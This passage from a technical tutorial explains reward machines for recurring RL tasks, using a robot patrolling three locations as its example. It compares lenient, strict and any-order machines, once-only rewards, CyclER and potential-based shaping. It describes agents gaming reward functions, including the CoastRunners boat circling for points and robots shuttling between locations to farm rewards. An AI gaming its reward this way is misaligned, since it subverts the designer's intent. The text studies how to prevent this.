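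The machine can forbid mistakes altogether by moving to a terminal state the first time the agent reaches a subgoal out of order. Toro Icarte and colleagues use both conventions in a simulated box of moving coloured balls. Eight of their ten tasks use "then", which lets the agent touch other balls along the way. The other two use "strict-then", and the agent fails if it touches a ball of the wrong colour. Those tasks end after one sequence. In a recurring task, a machine with a failure state requires the agent to avoid mistakes for the whole infinite run. This is not a fairness property, because after one early mistake the run fails regardless of what the agent does later.

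A strict order can also make the task impossible. Suppose a wall now separates cells 9 and 0. The robot can return from C to A only through B, so it can never visit B, C and A consecutively, and a strict machine never rewards even one lap. The lenient machine still gives a reward every 10 steps. Before choosing a strict machine, a designer should check that the agent can get from each subgoal to the next without passing through another one.

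### Machines that accept any order

In some tasks, the robot can visit the subgoals in any order. An any-order machine records the set of subgoals visited since the last cycle ended. It starts with the empty set and adds the subgoals in each label it reads. When a label completes the set, the machine gives a reward of 1 and returns to the empty set.

The full set is never a state because the machine empties it as soon as it is complete, so an any-order machine with n subgoals has 2ⁿ − 1 states. The patrol machine has seven: ∅, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. With ten subgoals, an any-order machine has 1,023 states, while an ordered machine has 10.

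No machine with fewer states can give reward at exactly the same steps. For any two different sets of visited subgoals, we can call them V and W so that some subgoal x is in V but not in W. Suppose the agent then visits every subgoal except x. If the machine started in V, it completes the cycle along the way and gives a reward, but if it started in W, x is still missing and it gives none. The two sets therefore need different states.

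Many tasks fix part of the order, so they need fewer states than tasks that allow any order. In a gridworld based on the game Minecraft, Toro Icarte and colleagues define making a bridge as getting iron and wood in either order, then using a factory. Before the task is complete, the agent can have nothing, iron, wood, or both, so the reward machine needs four waiting states. A fixed order would require three, and allowing any order would require seven.

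The equivalence with GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C also holds for the any-order machine. Each completed cycle includes a visit to every subgoal, and if every subgoal recurs, every cycle eventually finishes. The extra states therefore do not change which infinite runs satisfy the formula, but they let the clockwise and anticlockwise circuits earn reward at the same rate, one reward per 10 steps.

The drawback is that the robot can now earn rewards more often than by following either circuit. Starting from A, it goes to B (step 1), back to A (step 2), and then anticlockwise to C (step 7), completing a lap. It then steps to cell 6 and back to C (step 9), and continues anticlockwise to B (step 13) and A (step 14), completing another. The machine gives a reward every 7 steps, because a quick return to the place where a lap has just ended counts towards the next lap. But the robot leaves each location unvisited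 for 12 steps at a time, compared with 10 on a plain circuit.

The table gives the number of steps per reward when the robot repeats each route forever.

| Route from A | Lenient (3 states) | Strict (3 states) | Any-order (7 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise circuit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Anticlockwise circuit | 20 | never pays | 10 |
| To C through B, and back the same way | 10 | never pays | 10 |
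| The 14-step route with quick returns | 14 | never pays | 7 |
| Shuttling between A and B | never pays | never pays | never pays |

For most patrols, the lenient machine is the sensible default because it is small, it recognises the right infinite runs, and its fixed order prevents the trick with quick returns.

### Generating the machine from a sentence

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Gemma-4-31B, to write the reward machine from a task description in English, so designers don't have to write it by hand. The same model also uses images of the environment to determine which propositions are true. One of the paper's tasks is recurring. The agent must repeatedly go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, on an 8 × 8 grid with coloured shapes.

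Their prompt contains a rule for such tasks. The language model must produce a machine that returns to its initial state and gives a reward of +1 for each completed cycle. The machine must not use an accepting state, which in their definition ends the episode. It must also leave out reject states, which end the episode in failure, unless the description names something to avoid. A machine that follows the rule has three transitions, for red, green and blue, and the last one leads back to the initial state.

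The prompt also instructs the model to omit transitions that stay in the same state and give no reward. Any label without a listed transition therefore leaves the state unchanged, which makes the machine lenient. The word "then" is ambiguous about whether the agent may touch the blue triangle on its way from red to green, but under this rule it may. An agent that visits the triangles in reverse still earns +1 for every two circuits.

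Gemma-4-31B wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' version in all ten runs on this task, and did so again when it also had to invent the propositions. Parac and colleagues checked only the label sequences that complete one cycle, which is enough if the machine returns to its start state, because each later cycle then repeats the first. They trained their agents on the expert-written machines. The result shows that a model can follow the rule when the description plainly calls for it, but it comes from one short task with three subgoals in a fixed order.

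### Labels that stay true

A reward machine reads a label at every step, even when nothing new has happened. This is harmless in the lenient patrol machine. If the wheels slip and the robot spends an extra step at C, the machine is already in wait-A and ignores the second C.

The strict machine treats the second C as an out-of-order subgoal and cancels the lap. If each move has a 0.1 chance of leaving the robot in place, the clockwise robot loses one reward in ten this way. Staying in place at A or B only delays the robot, because in this table a repeated A or B happens to leave the machine's state unchanged.

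Lenient machines have a different problem when conditions persist. Parac and colleagues also use an environment with a robot arm, a drawer and a window. None of its tasks is recurring, but suppose the arm had to open the drawer and then the window, again and again. The obvious machine has two states. It moves to the second state when the label contains "drawer open", then gives a reward and returns to the first when the label contains "window open". After the first cycle, the drawer and window stay open, so every label contains both propositions and the machine gives a reward at every second step while the arm does nothing.

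The machine implements its formula correctly here. A run in which the drawer and window both stay open forever satisfies GF (drawer open) ∧ GF (window open). The propositions are wrong for the task, because they describe the drawer and window being open rather than being opened.

The remedy is a proposition that is true only at the step when the event happens. A labelling function that depends only on the current state cannot always provide one, but the general definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues uses the whole step, L(s, a, s′). "The drawer opens" can then be true when the drawer is closed in s and open in s′, so the arm must close the drawer before it can earn another reward for opening it. Similarly, "arrives at C" is true when s′ is cell 5 and s is not, which also protects the strict machine when the wheels slip.

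Parac and colleagues distinguish lasting conditions from momentary ones in their prompts. If a lasting condition can become false again, they ask for backward transitions, which undo the machine's progress when that happens. These transitions would not help with the drawer, because it never closes.

### Subgoals that come true together

The patrol locations are in different cells, so no label contains two of them. Suppose the designer moves C into B's cell. A robot that shuttles between A and that cell then visits all three locations every 2 steps, but the lenient machine moves at most one state per label. The first {B, C} moves it from wait-B to wait-C, and it needs a second {B, C} to reach wait-A, so it gives a reward every 4 steps.

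The equivalence proof still holds because it does not depend on subgoals occurring separately. If the slower rewards matter, the designer can let the machine move past every awaited subgoal that the label contains, so that {B, C} leads directly from wait-B to wait-A. The machine must stop advancing when it completes a cycle, because otherwise a label containing all three subgoals would send it round the cycle forever. The any-order machine does not need this rule because it adds both subgoals to its set in one step.

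Simultaneous subgoals are harder to ignore in a strict machine. In wait-B, the label {B, C} contains both the awaited subgoal and one out of turn, so "advance on B" and "cancel on C" conflict. Three propositions give eight possible labels, and the transition function must assign exactly one next state to each. Parac and colleagues tell their language model that no label may satisfy the conditions of two transitions from the same state. Even so, when the model also had to invent the propositions, 6 of its 120 machines were malformed, some because they were nondeterministic.

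### Ending the episode when a lap closes

Most published reward machines describe tasks that end, and a designer who adapts one to a patrol may leave the terminal state in place. The transition that completes the first lap then gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which changes the task from "keep patrolling" to "complete one lap".

In Q-learning, the usual update moves the estimated value of an action towards the reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. When the next machine state is terminal, the algorithm given by Toro Icarte and colleagues moves it towards the reward alone. With γ = 0.9, the clockwise robot's final step into A is worth 1 if the machine ends there and 1 + 0.9 × 0.595 ≈ 1.54 if it restarts, where 0.595 is the value of all future laps.

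In the plain corridor, restarting the machine does not change the best route, because the fastest single lap is also the start of the fastest patrol. It can change the route when the way a lap ends affects the next one. Suppose a chute at cell 8 drops the robot in one step into a closet at A that has no exit. Taking the chute completes the first lap at step 9 instead of step 10. If the machine ends after one lap, the chute is the better choice, with a return of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 against 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387. If the machine restarts, the chute still returns 0.430 because the robot cannot complete another lap, while continuing to patrol returns 0.595.

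A time limit on training can cause the same error even if the machine has no terminal state. In one recurring task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated two-legged runner goes back and forth between two points. The task's machine loops without a terminal state and gives a reward of 1,000 per lap, less a small penalty at each step for using force, but each run stops after 1,000 steps. Their algorithm also ignores future rewards when the environment reports a terminal state, so a program that reports the last permitted step as terminal would teach the agent to expect no reward after it. The training program should record that step as an interruption and keep the estimated value of the laps that would have followed.

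## Paying per visit, once only, or per completed lap

Two simpler alternatives to the restarting machine reward the robot directly for reaching places, and both fail on the patrol, for different reasons. The first gives the robot a reward of 1 every time it reaches A, B or C. The second gives it a reward of 1 only the first time it reaches each of them.

The table compares them with the lenient patrol machine, which gives a reward of 1 per lap. The discount factor is again 0.9, and starting at A doesn't count as a visit.

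| Route from A | Per visit: average per step | Per visit: discounted | Once only: total | Once only: discounted | Per lap: average per step | Per lap: discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttling between A and B | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Clockwise patrol | 0.3 | 3.14 | 3 | 2.04 | 0.1 | 0.595 |
| One clockwise lap, then shuttling between A and cell 9 | 0.5 | 3.70 | 3 | 2.04 | 0 | 0.387 |
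| To B, back to A, anticlockwise to C, then shuttling between C and cell 6 | 0.5 | 4.70 | 3 | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |

With a reward per visit, the shuttling robot earns 1 on every step, which gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The clockwise robot earns 1 on steps 1, 5 and 10 of each lap. That averages 3/10 = 0.3 per step, and the discounted return is (1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁹)/(1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.14. Shuttling is optimal under any discount factor, because no policy can earn more than 1 per step. A trip from B to C and back takes eight steps and earns 2, while shuttling earns 8 in that time.

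Making C worth more does not help either, because whatever positive rewards the designer picks, shuttling between some pair of cells earns more than the patrol. Suppose visits to A, B and C earn a, b and c. The patrol averages (a + b + c)/10 per step. A robot that shuttles between the most valuable location and a neighbouring cell averages at least half the largest reward per step. The largest reward is at least a third of the sum, so this robot averages at least (a + b + c)/6.

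Only the reward per lap ranks the patrol first among these four routes. The shuttling robot never reaches C, so it earns nothing.

### A boat that went in circles

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported a real case of looping for points in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

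The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The three targets play the same part as A and B in the patrol. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to the real goal, and says that this reward changed the best policy to going in circles. In the original account, though, the score came from the targets, and there was no separate reward for progress to add them to.

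If each target had given points only once, the agent could have scored only three times in the lagoon and would have had no reason to stay. This fix is reasonable for a race because a race is supposed to end.

### What a once-only reward leaves undecided

In the patrol example, a once-only reward totals 3 for any policy that reaches all three places. The average over the first n steps is therefore at most 3/n, which tends to zero as n grows, so every policy, good or bad, has a limit-average reward of 0.

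Discounting distinguishes between some policies, but only by how soon they collect the three rewards. The best route goes to B (step 1), back to A (step 2) and then anticlockwise to C (step 7), for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 2.43. The clockwise robot gets 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁹ ≈ 2.04, because it reaches A last.

Once-only rewards give a robot no incentive to continue a recurring task after it has collected them all. Let T be the step on which the robot collects its last reward. Every later reward is 0 whatever the robot does, so every policy has a value of 0 in every state from then on. Two policies that behave identically up to step T therefore have the same return, for any discount factor. In the table, the robot that patrols forever and the robot that stops after one lap both get 2.04.

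More training or a better algorithm can't break this tie, because the objective causes it. Every reward after step T is zero, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would correctly conclude that both directions have the same value.

The robot may still patrol by luck. If its program breaks ties by taking the first action on a list, and that action is "clockwise", it will go round forever. But this behaviour depends on the order of the list, and a very small penalty for moving can change it. Suppose the robot could also rest, and each move had a penalty of 0.01. After the last once-only reward, moving forever would be worth −0.01/(1 − 0.9) = −0.1 and resting would be worth 0, so the robot should stop. With a reward of 1 per lap, patrolling would still be worth 0.595 − 0.1 = 0.495, and it would stay worthwhile for any penalty below about 0.059 per move.

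### When the agent can't see what it has already earned

Once-only rewards often have a second fault, which is easy to confuse with the indifference. The move from cell 0 to cell 1 earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0 every time after that. If the robot observes only its cell, the reward is not Markovian with respect to the cells, as in the task "B, then C".

The repair is again to add the missing information to the state. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* that rewarding only the first time a goal is achieved requires one extra bit of state, which records whether the goal has already been true. In their example, the agent starts in a state where p is false and earns a reward the first time p holds. Action a makes p true with probability 0.1, and action b does so with probability 0.5. The agent can later return to the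 state where p is false.

If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, always choosing b has value 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 at the start, and always choosing a has value 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.47. Once the agent has received its reward, both have value 0. The extra bit lets the agent distinguish before the reward from after it, but the agent has no reason to prefer either action afterwards.

The patrol needs three bits to record which locations have been visited, one per location, so there are up to 80 pairs of a cell and a visit record. In the ten pairs where all three bits are set, both actions always have value 0.

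Adding the bits can even make the patrol less likely. A robot that sees only its cell, and always moves in the same direction from a given cell, gets its highest return, 2.04, by going clockwise everywhere. (It may have trouble learning this, since the same move earns different rewards at different times.) It repeats the lap forever because it can't tell the second lap from the first. With the bits, the robot can take the seven-step route for a return of 2.43, but after that the reward no longer guides it.

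The second fault can also occur without the first. In an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020), a robot had to keep entering two rooms off a corridor, in any order, while avoiding four others. Their method rewards each room once per round. It includes a record of the rooms visited in the agent's state and clears that record when the round is complete. They compared it with an earlier method whose reward also depends on which goals remain, but whose state omits that information.

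With the earlier method, the corridor always looked the same to the agent, so a deterministic policy had to choose the same room every time. It could not visit both rooms infinitely often, and the learned policy failed the specification. Choosing a room at random would have satisfied it, but Q-learning normally settles on one action per state. With the method of Oura and colleagues, the agent learned to alternate between the rooms.

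### Restarting the episode

One defence of once-only rewards is that training usually runs in episodes, and each new episode makes the rewards available again. This is true of the standard set-up. Toro Icarte and colleagues' Q-learning algorithm for reward machines returns the machine to its start state at the beginning of every episode.

The robot learns from this how to make one round. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the best policy collects its third and last reward on step 7, and the other 993 steps teach the robot nothing about where to go. More episodes don't help, because the best policy still collects all its rewards in the first seven steps. When the robot goes to work in a building where nobody resets it, it completes one round and then has no learned reason to do anything in particular.

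The designer could make the resets part of the real task. If a clock restored the rewards every 1,000 steps, and the robot's return included rewards from before and after each reset, the robot would have a reason to make one round per 1,000 steps, so the timer would set how often it patrols. If completing a round restored the rewards instead, the designer would have recreated the reward machine that restarts after each round.

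Ending the episode at that moment would not be enough, because the robot would again have no reason to avoid the chute into the closet.

### Caps and shrinking rewards

Giving a reward only once is a special case of capping the total reward. Suppose every reward is at least a fixed amount c > 0 and the total can never exceed M. Then the agent can receive at most M/c rewards, and after the last one every way of continuing is worth the same. This is true whether the cap is three visits or a million laps.

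A high cap on the number of rewarded laps can be hard to detect from the discounted return. If the patrol machine stopped giving rewards after five laps, the clockwise robot's return from the start would fall only from 0.595 to 0.592. The robot would learn the right route for the first 50 steps, and the fault would appear only on step 51.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward capping among possible defences against agents that exploit their reward function, and mentions that a designer might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. Neither cap helps on the patrol, because a cap of 1 per step leaves the shuttling robot's reward unchanged, and a cap on the total eventually stops rewarding the patrol as well as the shuttling.

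Limiting the rate of reward is more promising. Thiébaux and colleagues give a formula that rewards an event only if it did not occur during the previous k steps. With k = 9, each location can give at most one reward every 10 steps, so no policy can average more than 0.3 per step, and the clockwise patrol reaches that maximum. The robot that shuttles between A and B earns nothing after its first few steps because it never stays away from either location long enough.

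But the designer has to know the lap time to choose k. With k = 10, the plain circuit earns nothing, since the robot is always back one step too soon. With k = 3, the robot can do better by ignoring C:

1. From B, it goes two cells clockwise and returns to B (4 steps, one reward).
2. It moves to A (1 step, one reward).
3. It goes two cells anticlockwise and returns to A (4 steps, one reward).
4. It moves to B (1 step, one reward).

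That makes four rewards in 10 steps, an average of 0.4 per step, compared with 0.3 for the patrol. The restarting machine needs no such number and has three states, whereas the rate limit needs a separate step counter for each location.

Shrinking the rewards also keeps the total finite. If the nth lap earns 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but every lap still earns a reward. This behaves much like discounting, except that the discount applies per lap instead of per step, so a robot that completes infinitely many laps gets 10 in total, however slowly it goes.

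An objective that ignores speed can be useful, because a reward per lap with ordinary discounting may favour a fast but risky route. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, with a dangling wire blocking the way between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A through D and C to B and then back the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens a shorter lap.

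If each side of the square takes the same time, the safe route covers six sides per round and averages 1/6 ≈ 0.167 rounds per side. The risky plan covers four and averages 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, so it earns more from a reward per round when the discount factor is close to 1. If rewards instead shrink by a tenth per round, with no other discounting, the safe route is worth 10 and the risky plan 8.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) developed this idea for Büchi automata. Its "eventual discounting" gives a reward of 1 at every visit to an accepting state and discounts by γ only at those visits.

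They put the shrinkage in the discount and leave the reward itself at 1, which matters for two reasons. Shrinking rewards would require a machine that counts laps without limit, which no reward machine can do, and would eventually fall below any fixed energy penalty. If a ten-step lap carries a penalty of 0.1 and resting carries none, the 22nd lap earns 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109 and is just worth making, while the 23rd earns 0.098 and is not. If the lap-by-lap discount applies to the energy penalties as well, the robot faces the same choice at the start of every lap, so it has as much reason to make the 23rd lap as the first.

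### Where anti-loop rules belong

Rules against repeated rewards suit tasks that should end. Thiébaux and colleagues describe the typical case as a goal that becomes irrelevant once the agent has achieved it. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners often give a one-time reward for each subgoal on the way to a final goal. It also shows that an agent can stay at an intermediate state forever if it can revisit that state and the designer has chosen the rewards badly. After the last reward, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, but this does no harm in these tasks because reaching the goal ends the episode.

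The MineRL competition, in which agents had to obtain a diamond in the game Minecraft, used rewards of this kind. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent earned a reward only the first time it completed each step towards the diamond, so it could not raise its score by repeatedly chopping wood. The first step was worth 1, each later step was worth twice the one before, and the diamond was worth four times the step before it.

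Even here, rewarding each item only once was slightly too strict. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an entry to the competition, points out that agents needed several copies of the basic materials to make their tools but earned nothing after the first. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) tried a looser cap, which rewards each needed item until the agent has the required amount. This works because a recipe requires a known number of each item, but no finite cap is large enough for a patrol, which must visit A infinitely many times.

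## Rewarding progress within a lap

A reward that comes only at the end of a lap, which researchers call a sparse reward, is hard to find by trial and error. Suppose an untrained robot chooses its direction by coin toss at every cell of the patrol corridor. On a ring of ten cells, it needs k(10 − k) steps on average to reach a cell k steps away. The lenient machine, which ignores subgoals reached out of turn, gives its first reward after an average of 9 + 24 + 25 = 58 steps. On a ring of 100 cells with the same proportions, the average is 5,800. Until the first reward, every reward is 0, so the robot has no evidence that any move is better than another.

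Smaller rewards during the lap give the robot something to learn from sooner. They can also bring back oscillation if the robot can earn the same partial reward repeatedly without finishing a lap.

### Paying each subgoal when it is due

The simplest change is to give a reward of 1 whenever the lenient machine advances. The clockwise robot then earns 1 at steps 1, 5 and 10 of each lap, and the coin-tossing robot gets its first reward after 9 steps on average. The robot that shuttles between A and B earns 1 at step 1, when it reaches B. It earns nothing after that, because the machine next advances only when the robot reaches C.

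With n subgoals, a robot can collect at most n − 1 of these rewards without finishing a lap, because n advances take the machine through a full cycle. After T steps, the total is n times the number of completed laps, plus at most n − 1. Divided by T, that remainder goes to zero as T grows, so the long-run average is exactly n times the average with one reward per lap. Both reward schemes therefore rank all policies in the same order.

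With discounting, rewards for progress within a lap can make a robot that gets stuck partway earn more than one that keeps patrolling. Suppose the ring of 100 cells, with B at cell 10 and C at cell 50, also has a cupboard next to cell 11 that counts as C but has no exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that goes to B and then into the cupboard earns 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.701. The patrol earns only 0.393, because its second reward arrives at step 50. If the robot were rewarded only for each full lap, the cupboard route would earn 0 and the patrol about 0.00003. The patrol would then earn more, but a learner could hardly detect the difference.

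The same bound of n − 1 holds when the subgoals can come in any order and the agent earns a reward for each one it reaches for the first time in the current round. Oura and colleagues reward their robot this way and show that their method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1, though 0.9 is too low in the cupboard example.

### How cancelled laps reopen the loop

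Rewarding due subgoals fails on the strict machine, which cancels the lap when the robot reaches a subgoal out of turn. A robot that shuttles between A and B gets a reward of 1 at B. Returning to A cancels the lap and puts the machine back in wait-B, so the robot gets another 1 on its next visit to B. It averages 0.5 per step, compared with 0.3 for the patrol.

Starting the cycle at a different subgoal does not help. The next table shows the same shuttling with a machine that waits for A, then B, then C, and returns to its initial state after any error.

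| Label | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | wait-A | wait-B | 1 |
| {B} | wait-B | wait-C | 1 |
| {A} | wait-C | wait-A (lap cancelled) | 0 |
| {B} | wait-A | wait-A | 0 |

The robot repeats these four steps forever and earns 2 each time, which is again 0.5 per step. If a designer counted the visit to A that cancels one lap as the first subgoal of the next, and rewarded it, the robot would earn 1 on every step, as it does with a reward per visit.

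The loop exists because cancelling a lap makes its rewards available again. The designer can prevent it by tracking which rewards the robot has received and not giving them again until it finishes a lap, or by subtracting them when the robot loses its progress.

### Paying each transition once per lap

CyclER (Cycle Experience Replay) uses a memory of this kind. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, designed it for agents that aim both to satisfy a temporal-logic formula and to collect an ordinary reward, such as a bonus for saving energy. They train the agent on the ordinary reward plus λ times a reward for the formula. If the formula's reward comes only at accepting states of the automaton, the agent tends to find the ordinary reward first and ignore the formula.

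The method works as follows:

1. Before training, a search lists every loop-free path from the automaton's start to an accepting state, and every loop-free path from one accepting state to the next. The second kind includes paths that return to the same accepting state, and Shah and colleagues call them accepting cycles.
2. While the agent acts, the program records which automaton transitions it has taken since the last accepting state. The agent observes this record along with the environment and automaton states.
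3. When the agent reaches an accepting state, or the episode ends, the program scores the steps since the last accepting state against each listed path. For a path with m transitions, the agent earns 1/m the first time it takes each of them, and 0 for repeats and for all other transitions.
4. The program picks the path with the highest total and assigns its rewards to those steps retroactively.
5. It clears the record, and the agent can earn everything again.

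In the running example, the agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding a blue one. Suppose the episode ends after it has visited red and then green. A path that requires all three colours at once gives a reward of 0, and a path that requires red, then yellow and green together, gives 1/2. The path red, green, yellow gives 1/3 for each of the two visits. The program uses this path because its total is the highest, so the agent receives 2/3 although it never reached the accepting state.

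The designer doesn't have to know which paths are possible. No agent can complete the second path, because the yellow and green regions don't overlap. That path can still determine the reward early on, because an agent that reaches only red gets 1/2 from it and only 1/3 from the feasible path. But it can never give the full reward of 1, so an agent that makes more progress soon earns more from a path it can complete. A reward machine couldn't assign rewards this way, because the reward for a step here depends on what the agent does later.

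The lenient patrol machine has only one accepting cycle, with three transitions, so CyclER gives 1/3 for each due subgoal. The record has no effect there, because the machine cannot repeat a transition without finishing a lap. But on the strict machine, cancelling the lap does not clear the record, so the shuttling robot earns 1/3 at its first visit to B and nothing at later visits.

Shah and colleagues justify the record with a similar counterexample. Their automaton has an accepting cycle through states 3, 1 and 2, where 3 is accepting, and another loop through 1, 2 and 0. Both include the transition from 1 to 2. If the agent earned 1/3 every time it took that transition, it could repeat the second loop forever and collect unlimited reward without reaching state 3. In the strict patrol machine, the transition from wait-B to wait-C likewise belongs both to the full lap and to the loop that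 cancels it.

With the record, the agent earns exactly 1 per lap, however many detours it takes. This is because deleting the loops from any walk between two accepting states leaves one of the listed paths, and the agent has taken each transition on that path at least once. CyclER also uses the eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues, so the agent earns as much for a slow lap as for a fast one.

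The guarantee assumes that runs which fail the formula never visit an accepting state after some fixed step M. For any ε > 0, a discount factor γ of at least (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)) then keeps (1 − γ) times the expected shaped return within ε of the probability of satisfying the formula. For M = 100 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.9995. The assumption excludes some ordinary robots. A robot with a one in a thousand chance of breaking down on each lap can complete any number of laps before it fails, so no fixed M covers every failing run.

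### What the CyclER experiments found

Shah and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds with continuous movement:

- In FlatWorld, a point moves around a plane with the coloured regions described above. Small purple regions give the ordinary reward.
- In ZonesEnv, a robot with distance sensors must keep visiting four coloured zones, and it loses a little ordinary reward in hazard areas.
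- In ButtonsEnv, the robot must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and it can collect bonuses elsewhere.

They trained each method five times from different random seeds, then ran the best policies for longer than a training episode to allow several rounds. LCER, the comparison method from Voloshin and colleagues, gives a reward only at accepting states. TLTL and BHNR score a whole run, or a window of it, by how nearly it satisfies the formula. The numbers are average visits to an accepting state per run.

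| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER without the ordinary reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The LCER agents learned to collect bonuses. In FlatWorld they ignored the formula and averaged 103.4 in ordinary reward, against 45.3 for CyclER. Removing the ordinary reward helped only partly. In one FlatWorld example, an LCER agent trained without it completed the task once and then turned back, making no obvious progress towards a second round.

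FlatWorld gives the clearest evidence for rewarding transitions, because in the other two worlds CyclER also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the next region or button. TLTL and BHNR had distance information too, so distance alone was not enough, but Shah and colleagues do not report how CyclER performs in those two worlds without it. TLTL and BHNR have another problem with recurring tasks, because they give nearly the same score to a run that completes the task twice and one that completes it three times.

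The results also depend on λ, the weight on the formula. In FlatWorld, agents trained with a λ of 100 or 200 did not learn the task, while those trained with 300 or 400 made about two visits per run. Shah and colleagues have no systematic way to choose λ in advance. On an easier FlatWorld task with two regions to visit and no ordinary reward, LCER succeeded consistently, though CyclER learned faster and reached a higher reward.

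CyclER doesn't help when a task has no intermediate transitions. For GF A, the only useful event is a visit to A, and the agent must find A unaided unless the designer supplies a distance. With many subgoals, the difficulty is the number of paths to list. The automaton for the four zones already had 44 accepting cycles, and ten subgoals that can be reached in any order, one at a time, have 10! ≈ 3.6 million possible orders.

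### The accepting frontier

An older method tracks subgoals instead of transitions. It uses a generalised Büchi automaton, which for the patrol has one accepting set for each location. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) defines an "accepting frontier" that initially contains all the sets. Visiting a set removes it from the frontier, and removing the last set resets the frontier. The agent earns rewards for visiting sets in the frontier, so it can always earn a reward by going somewhere it has not been in the current round.

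If the reset restores every set, the frontier works like the any-order machine with a reward for each new subgoal, so shuttling between A and B earns at most 2 rewards. Quick returns still raise the reward rate, though. The 14-step route that completes two rounds earns 6 rewards, or 0.43 per step, compared with 0.3 for a plain circuit. This loop is not harmful, because the robot keeps visiting all three locations.

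The frontier divides a lap into parts only if the automaton has several accepting sets. The strict patrol machine has a single accepting transition, so the frontier contains one set and the robot gets no reward until the end of the lap. CyclER would split the same lap into thirds.

The agent also needs to know what the frontier contains, just as the robot in Oura and colleagues' corridor experiment needed a record of the rooms it had visited. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) build a frontier into the automaton. They report that this makes rewards less sparse, improves learning and lets the agent use a deterministic policy.

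Discounting between subgoals is a separate choice. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) suggests, as one option, applying the discount only at steps that earn a positive reward. As with eventual discounting, taking many steps to reach the next subgoal then doesn't reduce the return.

### Potential-based shaping on a cycle

The alternative to remembering partial rewards is to take them back when the agent loses progress. Potential-based shaping does this systematically. The designer assigns a number Φ(u), called the potential, to each machine state u. Every step that takes the machine from u to u′ then earns an extra

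γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such terms leave the optimal policies unchanged when the agent maximises discounted return. To see why, add up the extra rewards over T steps:

(γΦ(u₁) − Φ(u₀)) + γ(γΦ(u₂) − Φ(u₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(u_T) − Φ(u_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀).

In the sum, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so these terms cancel. The machine has finitely many states, so the potentials are bounded and γᵀΦ(u_T) tends to 0 as T grows. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(u₀).

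Restarting the machine does not change this. A lap that starts at step t and takes L steps begins and ends in wait-B, so it contributes γᵗ⁺ᴸΦ(wait-B) − γᵗΦ(wait-B). The next lap contributes −γᵗ⁺ᴸΦ(wait-B) at its start, which cancels the first of these terms. However, the designer must apply the shaping term to every transition, even those that complete or cancel a lap. Omitting it from transitions that cancel a lap would bring back the strict machine's loop.

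Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label at every step, and find the value v(u) of each state by value iteration. For the lenient patrol machine with γ = 0.9, the values must satisfy

- v(wait-B) = 0.9 v(wait-C)
- v(wait-C) = 0.9 v(wait-A)
- v(wait-A) = 1 + 0.9 v(wait-B).

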